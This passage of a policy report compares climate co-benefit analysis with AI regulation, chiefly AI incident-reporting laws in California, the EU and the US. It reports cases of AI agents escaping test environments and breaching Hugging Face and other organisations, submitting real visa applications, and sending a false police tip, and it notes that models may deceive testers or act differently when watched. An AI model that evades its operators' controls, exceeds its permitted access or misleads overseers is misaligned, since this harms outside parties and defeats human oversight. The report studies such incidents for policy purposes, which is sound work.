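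Electric cars can also move pollution from one group of people to another. Peng, Campos Morales and colleagues note in *Effects of the low-carbon energy transition on air pollution and health* that the air may get worse near the fossil-fuel power stations that charge the cars, or near battery factories. A national total could show a clear gain and completely hide this local harm.

Carbon trading raises a similar concern about who loses. Since 2013 California has required large emitters to hold a tradable permit for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. A refinery in a poor district can therefore buy permits and keep polluting while a plant elsewhere cuts its emissions. Cushing and colleagues (2018), in *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity*, compared emissions in 2011–2012 with those in 2013–2015 and matched each facility to census data on its neighbours. They found that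 52 per cent of regulated facilities had higher average emissions after trading began. Neighbourhoods where emissions rose had larger shares of poor residents and people of colour than those where emissions fell.

Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* They compared regulated facilities with ones outside the market to estimate what would have happened without it, and modelled the wind to work out where the pollution went. In their results, the pollution gap between disadvantaged and other communities had been widening before 2013 and narrowed afterwards.

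Both findings can be true. Cushing and colleagues show what happened near these facilities after trading began, but a growing economy could have raised emissions even without California's carbon market. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng tried to isolate the market's effect, which matters more for judging the policy. Their estimate depends on unregulated facilities being a fair comparison, and the air can get worse in some neighbourhoods even when it improves on average. Still, their study is the better evidence on whether carbon trading harmed poor districts overall, and it suggests that trading did not.

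### Which benefits count: the mercury rule

Once researchers find a side effect, officials have to decide whether to count it. The longest US dispute over this concerns a 2012 rule in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal- and oil-fired power plants. The equipment that plants install to meet such limits also removes fine particles and sulphur dioxide.

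In 2011, the EPA estimated that its mercury rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and that the resulting drop in particle pollution would be worth $33 billion to $90 billion, as the science news site Labroots (2020) reported. The direct health gains from less mercury came to at most $6.2 million, according to IISD's *What Trump's Latest EPA Rollbacks Can Teach Us*. The rule's estimated benefits therefore exceeded its cost only if the agency was allowed to count the gains from less particle pollution.

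| What counts | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury only | Up to $0.006 billion | $9.6 billion | −$9.6 billion |
| Mercury and particles | $33–90 billion | $9.6 billion | +$23 billion to +$80 billion |

The mercury figure is so low partly because the EPA priced only one effect, IQ loss in children whose families eat freshwater fish they catch themselves. Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Flaws in a Mercury Regulatory Analysis*, complained that the agency later ignored newer research on other direct benefits. A low benefit figure can mean that the effect is small or that nobody has managed to price it.

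In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the EPA had to consider cost when deciding whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary" (Hart-Curran, 2026, *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*). The Court left open whether the agency could count side benefits against that cost, and the answer has since changed with the president. According to the National Law Review, in 2020 the EPA compared costs mainly with the direct benefits and found regulation unjustified. In 2023 and 2024 the agency reversed that finding and tightened the standards, relying partly on the broader health gains.

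People who want to exclude side benefits have a reasonable worry about legal authority. If Congress tells an agency to control mercury, and nearly all of the benefit comes from reducing particles, the agency may be using one law to regulate what another law covers. Economists mostly reply that an avoided death is worth the same whatever the rule was for. Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, call co-benefits "simply a semantic category of benefits". They studied federal air-quality rules and found that in nearly half of cases co-benefits determined whether measured benefits exceeded costs.

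They also address two more technical objections. The first is double counting, where analysts credit two rules with the same cut in pollution. A careful baseline prevents this. The second is that a rule aimed directly at particles might achieve the same gain for less money. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to compare the two rules before choosing, but not to record the mercury rule's gain as zero. What a statute permits an agency to weigh is a legal question, and the answer doesn't change how many people the rule saves.

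### How the EPA counts in 2026

The EPA has now gone further than it did in 2020. On 12 January 2026, it published a rule on gas turbines and announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine-particle pollution and ozone, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). In February, it repealed the 2024 additions to the mercury rule on the same basis. Hart-Curran compares the two analyses of those additions. Both cover 2028 to 2037, but the 2024 analysis uses 2019 dollars and the 2026 analysis uses 2024 dollars.

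| Effect | 2024 analysis, adopting the standards | 2026 analysis, repealing them |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | $790 million in costs | $670 million in savings |
| Health effects of particles and ozone | $260 million gained | No estimate |
| Climate effects | $130 million gained | No estimate |
| Mercury | About 900–1,000 pounds less a year, not priced | 76–1,531 pounds more a year, not priced |

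EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) gives the agency's reasons. Estimating deaths involves many uncertain steps, and leading studies of the risk sometimes differ by a factor of two or more. The agency also doubts the estimates for air that already meets the national standards. Its science advisers had urged it in 2024 to describe the uncertainty better. The EPA still used an atmospheric model to map how the repeal would change particles and ozone, and found small increases in some places and small decreases in others, but it did not estimate the resulting deaths and illnesses. A spokesperson told Axios, in *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that not monetising health effects does not mean not valuing them, and the agency promised to resume monetising them once its models are good enough.

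The uncertainty is real, but it calls for a range of estimates rather than a blank, which anyone subtracting costs from benefits will treat as zero. The science advisers had asked for a single pooled estimate of deaths with its margin of error. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that the EPA does not apply the same caution to costs. In the turbine analysis, the agency spent six lines on the uncertainty in its cost estimates and conceded that they might be too high. As for air that meets the standards, the paper notes that officials choose a standard as a matter of policy, and that most expert reviews have found no safe level of fine particles.

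But counting everything would not have settled the case for the mercury additions. In the 2024 analysis, priced benefits were $390 million and costs were $790 million, so the EPA had to argue that the unpriced benefits of less mercury were significant. In 2026 it also argued directly for repeal, saying that the cancer risk left under the 2012 rule was already below one in a million.

Much larger sums depended on the EPA's decision in September 2026 to repeal most limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a review for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, cites the EPA's estimate that the repeal will save $160 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than twice the savings, not counting damage from climate change. It projects that the repeal,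 together with finished and proposed rollbacks for cars, will lead to 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. These health figures are projections from the kind of modelling that the EPA distrusts. But the estimate for power plants would have to be more than double the true figure before the savings exceeded the harm to health alone.

### Two goals usually need two rules

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave a general reason to be cautious about policies with two purposes. In *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), he showed that a government can hit all its independent targets only if it has at least as many independent instruments. An instrument is anything the government can set, such as a tax rate.

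Suppose a government wants to cut carbon dioxide by 10 units and particles by 8. It has a fuel tax, and each step of the tax cuts carbon dioxide by 2 units and particles by 1. At five steps it hits the carbon target but cuts particles by only 5. At eight steps it hits the particle target, but carbon dioxide falls by 16, which costs far more than the government meant to spend. Now add a rule on smokestack filters, each step of which cuts particles by 1 and does nothing else:

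carbon cut = 2 × tax

particle cut = (1 × tax) + (1 × filters)

Five steps of tax and three of filters meet both targets exactly. The second instrument has to cut carbon and particles in a different ratio from the first, so another tax that also cut two units of carbon for each unit of particles would not help.

A measure aimed at one harm can substantially reduce it without reducing another. Peng and colleagues report that fine particles in China's air fell by 29 per cent between 1990 and 2020, even though greenhouse gas emissions rose 3.3-fold. Particle levels fell mainly because of pollution-control equipment on vehicles and factories, not climate policy, and the equipment brought no climate benefit.

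Co-benefits are still useful under Tinbergen's rule. In the example, the tax produced more than half of the reduction in particles, so the government needed fewer filters. But the rule does mean that a legislature worried about both deepfakes and AI-assisted weapons should expect to need more than one law, even if some of those laws help with both.

### A scale for interactions

Effects that nobody can price are hard to compare in dollars. *Map the interactions between Sustainable Development Goals* (Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck, 2016) instead proposes a seven-point scale to show governments how progress on one of the United Nations' development goals would affect the others. Electricity in rural homes, for example, scores +1 for education because it lets children do their homework after dark, while higher consumption scores −2 for reducing waste. The right-hand column below adapts the scale's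 definitions to AI.

| Score | Name | Effect of an AI measure on a risk |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | The risk cannot be reduced without it |
| +2 | Reinforcing | It directly reduces the risk |
| +1 | Enabling | It creates conditions that help others reduce the risk |
| 0 | Consistent | It has no significant effect |
| −1 | Constraining | It limits the ways to reduce the risk |
| −2 | Counteracting | It makes the risk worse |
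| −3 | Cancelling | It makes reducing the risk impossible |

The scale describes the kind of effect more than its size. Low-sulphur ship fuel would score +2 for health and −2 for the climate, but adding these to get a neutral total would be a mistake, because one score represents lives and the other a change in temperature. Nilsson and colleagues also advise users to consider how certain an effect is and whether it is reversible. Each of the five AI measures gets separate scores for present harm and catastrophic risk at the end of its case. These scores are this report's judgement.

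### Five questions for an AI measure

The climate cases suggest what to ask before giving a score.

1. Do both risks share a cause that the measure acts on? Some AI risks are connected in the way that carbon dioxide and particles are connected by coal. If users can easily talk a chatbot out of its safeguards, it may help a fraudster and also someone who wants to make a nerve agent. A hiring tool that learned from biased decisions has a different fault, and better safeguards on chatbots will not correct it.

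2. Does its trigger reach both? A trigger is the condition that makes a legal duty apply. California's carbon market covers facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, so a smaller plant stays outside it however close it is to a school. An AI law that applies only after someone has died will likewise miss a near miss, an event that did little damage but could have done much more.

3. What outcomes have people observed? Peng and colleagues distinguish projections of what a policy will do from assessments of what it did. Volkswagen's cars did well in the laboratory and badly on the road. For an AI measure, the best evidence is a fall in the harm itself. Evidence that companies changed their systems is weaker, and a pile of completed forms is weaker still.

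4. What co-harms follow, and who bears them? The efficiency rule for coal plants would have raised deaths slightly because cheaper plants run for longer. Design can also change who gains. If Pennsylvania retired half of its coal generation by closing plants near disadvantaged communities first, deaths from fine particles there would fall by 11 per cent, Peng and colleagues report. If it closed the most expensive plants first, they would fall by 3.4 per cent. With AI, the losers might be small developers who cannot afford lawyers, or people whose private conversations end up in a regulator's files.

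5. Would a dedicated rule do better? China's filters cleaned the air without a carbon tax. If a plain ban on sexual deepfakes protects victims better than an elaborate duty on the largest developers, the developers' duty deserves little credit for protecting them, though it may still be worth having for other reasons.

A measure can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. For example, the mercury rule acted on a shared cause and produced a very large co-benefit, but critics could still ask whether a rule aimed at particles would have been cheaper.

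### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Climate researchers can count tonnes of carbon dioxide and, with more difficulty, deaths, and almost everyone accepts these units. Catastrophic AI risk has no agreed unit. One could try to use the same value of a statistical life. A measure that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people now alive, worth about $59 billion at the EPA's $7.4 million each. If it lowered the chance by only one in a billion, the figure would be $59 million. A $1 billion measure would be worth its cost in the first case but not the second, and a government could not determine from existing data which case it is in. The scores for catastrophic risk therefore depend much more on arguments about mechanisms than the scores for present harm do.

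Researchers studying AI measures also have few outcomes to observe, whereas air-pollution researchers have decades of monitor readings and health records for large populations. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the record so far would look the same whether a rule had prevented one or done nothing. Near misses and smaller accidents can help, but only if they resemble the feared disaster. Even present harms often go uncounted. For example, a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

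The last difference is that people adapt to measures. Sulphur dioxide behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI developer can train a model just below the amount of computing power at which a law applies, and a criminal whom one chatbot refuses can turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Some models may also behave better when they detect a test. Climate policy has this problem too. Volkswagen cheated on laboratory emissions tests, and the European Union later added road tests. But regulators could catch Volkswagen with a portable instrument because they knew which gas to look for. With AI they often will not know what to look for, and a measure that works in its first year may stop working by its third.

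## Incident reporting: California's law and the Hugging Face breach

Regulators can learn what to look for by requiring companies to report when an AI system goes wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, but notes that there was no agreed definition as of July 2025.

### From a report to a repair

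An incident report reduces harm only if someone notices that a system misbehaved, investigators work out why, other companies with similar systems learn of the findings, and all the companies involved correct the fault. Regulators can also use reports to spot new risks, and insurers can use them to set premiums.

In late 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later, in December, another airline's crew misunderstood a similar instruction and flew into the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system that collects reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers and shares the lessons with the whole industry.

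Incident reporting could help with both present harms and catastrophic risk. If one company reported that its chatbot's safeguards against encouraging self-harm weaken in long conversations, other companies could test for the same fault before another user died. If a developer reported that a model had escaped its test environment, other developers could check their own.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to exchange information privately about flaws in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The details of how companies use the agreement are unclear, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The agreement is also limited to national security and public safety, so it would do little for a rejected job applicant.

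### California's trigger

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. These developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.
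- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the statute's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, a model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. So only the clause on deception can apply before someone has been hurt or property damage has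 passed $1 billion.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.

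Every frontier developer has this duty, but only large ones, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, can be fined for ignoring it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the largest fine for one unreported incident would be about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The company is also the first to judge whether an event qualifies. An employee who disagrees has some legal protection. The definition in the act's whistleblower section is slightly wider, because it includes stolen weights that lead to property damage without injury.

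Legislators kept the trigger narrow to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they acknowledged in the act that such companies might need a further law later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of asking for information before imposing technical standards, but it depends on the law bringing in the information legislators need.

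### The Hugging Face breach

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download (Herbosch 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly, published a technical report, and let outsiders investigate.

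California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, even though a frontier model had evaded its developer's control and attacked another company, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state has since sued over the breach, but it could not rely on a mandatory report to learn of it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024.

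The officials' reading fits the law's text. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause is the closest match, and the exemption for tests might not have applied, because the test concerned hacking, not deception. Even so, the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

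One could reply that the gap did no harm, because OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway. The disclosure also had the effect that supporters of reporting hope for. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic, for example, reported that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

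Companies have been less forthcoming in other cases. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about a breach of a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. One of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves, such as browsing websites or running programs, had breached the portal. OpenAI apologised for the delay and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal had asked for a comment. Voluntary disclosure therefore lets companies decide whether and when to report an incident, even when they have the most reason to stay quiet.

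The United States has no general requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Federal rules require publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. These laws may not require a company to disclose alarming behaviour it sees in a test.

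### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also requires outside audits, take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident as California, and no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. The breach would therefore probably have gone unreported in all three states, despite the shorter deadline in New York and Illinois.

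The European Union's AI Act requires two groups to report serious incidents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. Suppliers of high-risk systems must report to the national authority where the incident happened, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. High-risk systems are AI for uses that the act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit and policing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

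Both duties define a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death or case of unlawful discrimination is enough.

| Law | Who reports | Lowest harm that can trigger a report | Deadline |
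|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | One injury from a loss of control, or deception that shows higher catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially as in California | 72 hours |
| EU, most powerful models | Developers of these models | One death or serious harm to health, or one breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay |
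| EU, high-risk systems | Suppliers of systems for listed uses | The same | Normally 15 days |

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that it did, because the breach caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure, rights violation or serious property damage. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Herbosch concludes that this breach was reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

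After the notification, the AI Office considered what OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed about their incidents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). California's statute requires its Office of Emergency Services to review reports but not to investigate. The EU's system has gaps too, since the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company.

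### Three events under four sets of rules

The table below compares the definitions using three events: the Hugging Face breach, a person who kills himself after long conversations in which a chatbot encouraged him, and hiring software that wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. The answers for the suicide and the rejection are readings of the definitions, not rulings by a regulator.

| Law | Hugging Face breach | Suicide after chatbot conversations | Wrongful rejection by hiring software |
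|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, according to the state | Almost certainly not | No |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not | Almost certainly not | No |
| EU, most powerful models | Disputed | Probably, if such a model ran the chatbot and contributed to the death | Only if such a model did the screening and the rejection was unlawful |
| EU, high-risk systems | No | Usually not, because general chatbots are not a listed use | Yes if it broke equality law, no if it was a simple mistake |

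The suicide probably falls outside California's law, which covers a death only if it results from a loss of control, stolen weights or a catastrophe with more than 50 victims. A chatbot that gives a user terrible replies is still answering the user, which is what its developer released it to do. A lawyer could argue that the developer had lost control of what the chatbot wrote, but this would stretch the meaning of "loss of control" a long way.

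Incident reporting works poorly for harms that look unremarkable individually, such as the applicant's rejection. European law covers that case only if the rejection broke a law that protects fundamental rights, such as a ban on sex discrimination. If the software misread a date on the résumé, the applicant still loses the job, but nobody has to report it. Even an unlawful rejection may go unreported, because the supplier can report only what it knows, and discrimination usually becomes visible when someone compares outcomes across hundreds of applicants.

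These results undercut the claim that incident reporting serves both goals. The three state laws would not cover either of the present harms in the table, and they probably would not cover the near miss. The EU's wider definition covers more of the present harms, mainly because the act applies to particular uses as well as large models.

### Reporting near misses

Two months after the breach, the research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief on what reporting laws had missed. It points out that although several jurisdictions already had such laws, the public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, the companies they had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators.

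Its main proposal is to make near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of a model. This would have covered the Hugging Face breach regardless of whether it caused injuries. The change matters more for catastrophic risk than for present harm, because regulators need evidence before a catastrophe happens, and they can get it from reports of models that escape a test but do little damage.

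GovAI also proposes measures for after detection, starting with independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses. The investigations of the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and found concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. Developers would have to preserve specified data, since investigators cannot reconstruct what an agent did if the company has deleted its logs. More reliable attribution would help investigators connect an agent to the company that ran it. The brief also suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, regulators would check that they carried out the plan, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

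A near-miss rule needs a minimum threshold. A developer may run enormous numbers of tests, and in many of them a model will try something it should not and fail. If developers had to report every such attempt, the Office of Emergency Services would receive mostly unimportant reports. A better rule would require a report when an agent crosses a boundary its operator set, whether or not anyone is hurt.

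California may move in this direction. In November 2026, the state recommended expanding safety incident reporting after dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

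### Beyond the largest models

Near-miss reporting would not help the rejected applicant if the hiring software used a small model. Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, criticize New York's law more broadly. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to an agent's danger, which depends more on how independently the agent acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, so running one would not require a frontier developer's permission.

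Matias and Zhang's memo also proposes extending reporting along the whole supply chain, including the companies that build products from a model and those that deploy them. The developer of an open-weight model often cannot see what happens after someone downloads it, so a reporting duty on the developer alone will miss those incidents. Extending the duty would cover many present harms, because a hospital or a children's website will notice an AI failure among its own users before the model's developer does.

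Matias and Zhang also doubt the quality of the reports. No standards exist for AI incidents, so two companies' reports of the same failure may not be comparable. Some models learn in training to mislead their testers, and could mislead incident investigators too. Some companies also have an incentive to avoid reporting. Matias and Zhang propose cheaper reporting tools, common standards and rules on conflicts of interest. The tools and standards should help with honest companies, but they will do less with a company that prefers not to look for problems, because it can't report those it hasn't found.

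Public databases already collect some of what the state laws exclude. The AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI established, contained more than 2,000 reports of harm by 2024. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also tracks incidents, and George Washington University keeps a database of AI lawsuits. These collections are useful for finding patterns in publicly known harms, but they contain few near misses and omit any harm that no journalist, researcher or victim notices.

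In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Arnold and Toner's research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed combining the two approaches. Companies would have to report some incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could easily submit their own reports. An independent agency would investigate the significant cases, and everyone would use one classification system. California has a small version of the public channel. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the state, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports, and a grieving family's report about a chatbot would probably not meet the definition.

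### The federal process

The federal government began to build its own reporting system in October 2026, just after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it found the real one on a State Department website. Nobody had hacked or tricked it. The department processed none of the applications.

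The leaders of President Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

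The next day, three federal agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

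This definition is much better suited to catastrophic risk than California's. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would probably both qualify. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. But the practices are voluntary. The definition also covers only agents that act without instructions, so it usually excludes biased résumé screeners and chatbots that harm users in ordinary conversations.

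The rest of the federal programme is still being developed. In November the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Michael was still working on reporting protocols with the companies at the time. On 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

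Reports can also be late because companies detect incidents late. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. California's 15-day limit starts when the company discovers the incident, so even if the law had covered the tip, most of the delay would have been legal. This gives companies more time to report if they monitor their agents badly. Requiring companies to keep and review logs would reduce such delays more than a shorter deadline would.

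### What breach-notification laws achieved

Nobody has yet measured whether AI incident reporting reduces harm, and there is no official count of California's reports. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the official listing, the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing so far. A count would also be hard to interpret, because zero reported incidents could mean that developers had none, that they hid some, or that the reporting trigger excluded the ones they had.

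The best comparison may be with laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked. American states adopted these laws at different times from 2003 onwards, so researchers could compare identity theft in states that had a law and states that did not yet have one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

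The benefit is real but small. The researchers cited an estimate that corporate breaches cause up to 35 per cent of known identity thefts. If so, the laws reduced overall identity theft by about 2 per cent at most (0.35 × 6.1). The true effect may be somewhat larger, because people who receive a warning are more likely to notice a theft and complain about it.

Notification letters let people close an account or freeze their credit, and the prospect of sending a million of them gives a company a reason to spend more on security. California's AI law makes little use of either effect. The reports go to a state office and are exempt from the public records law. The office can share them with legislators, the governor and other agencies, and companies may get details removed as trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) notes. The annual summary will be anonymous and combine all the incidents.

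Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report on how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and a company that expects publication will write less candidly. But neither reason justifies withholding the lesson from other developers or people at risk. A regulator could remove the technical details and still warn every company that a certain kind of test environment had failed.

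### The problem of unread reports

Even a law with a good trigger can fail if an agency collects reports and does nothing with them, as has happened with medical devices. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the US Food and Drug Administration had let manufacturers file many malfunction reports in a database the public could not see. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. Doctors who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers much safer than they were.

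NASA's aviation reporting system shows that incident reporting can work at high volume. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, screen the reports for urgent hazards and send out warnings. The system works because specialists are assigned to read the reports and because airlines usually know how to respond to the warnings.

California's law is closer to producing too few reports than too many. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. According to the paper, the state has to work out how to sort the incident information it receives and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. These two tasks conflict if the staff does not grow. A reporting requirement broad enough to include near misses, deaths linked to chatbots and biased hiring would bring in far more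 reports than a small emergency office could study, and its staff knows more about fires and earthquakes than about employment discrimination.

The better solution is to send different reports to different readers. A labour or civil rights agency could take the hiring cases, a health agency the suicides, and a technical team the models that escape control. They could share a database and a reporting form, so that the people watching for larger failures learn of a weakness that first appears in a chatbot case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, lists what an agency does after receiving a report as one of seven design choices. The three state laws specify who must report in far more detail than they specify what agencies do with the reports.

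### Scoring incident reporting

Incident reporting can help with both present harms and catastrophic risk when they share a cause. For example, a report can expose a weak chatbot safeguard that endangers ordinary users and could also help a terrorist. Reporting helps much less with biased hiring, because no single event stands out.

The reporting triggers cover far fewer incidents than they could. Those in California, New York and Illinois exclude almost all ordinary present harms, and probably also the near misses that would be most useful for reducing catastrophic risk. The EU's come closest to covering both. There is little evidence on outcomes. Developers found more incidents after the Hugging Face breach, which is evidence of better detection, but no law required the public disclosure that prompted those discoveries, and nobody has shown that harm fell.

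The co-harms look modest under current law. Candid reports can help someone who sues the company, which gives engineers a reason to write less down. A wider law would also put users' privacy at risk, especially in reports on suicides. That law should let companies submit a summary first and release users' conversations only to investigators who need them.

Dedicated rules would work better for some present harms. SB 243, a California law passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. This is a crude measure, but the state will learn more from it about chatbots and suicide than it can from SB 53. Checking hiring software's outcomes across many applicants would find discrimination that incident reports miss.

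On the seven-point scale, the state frontier laws therefore score 0 for present harm and +1 for catastrophic risk. The +1 is weak because it depends on the deception clause and on a reporting channel that legislators could widen. Incident reporting could score +1 for both if the laws used the EU's definition of harm and required reports of near misses, and if there were enough staff to read the reports. It would not score +2 for either, because a report only helps someone else reduce the risk.

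## Audits: New York City's hiring law and Illinois's frontier law

Incident reports rarely reveal biased hiring, because the bias appears in the combined results for many applicants. Usually only the employer and the software's supplier have those results, but an audit lets an outsider examine them.

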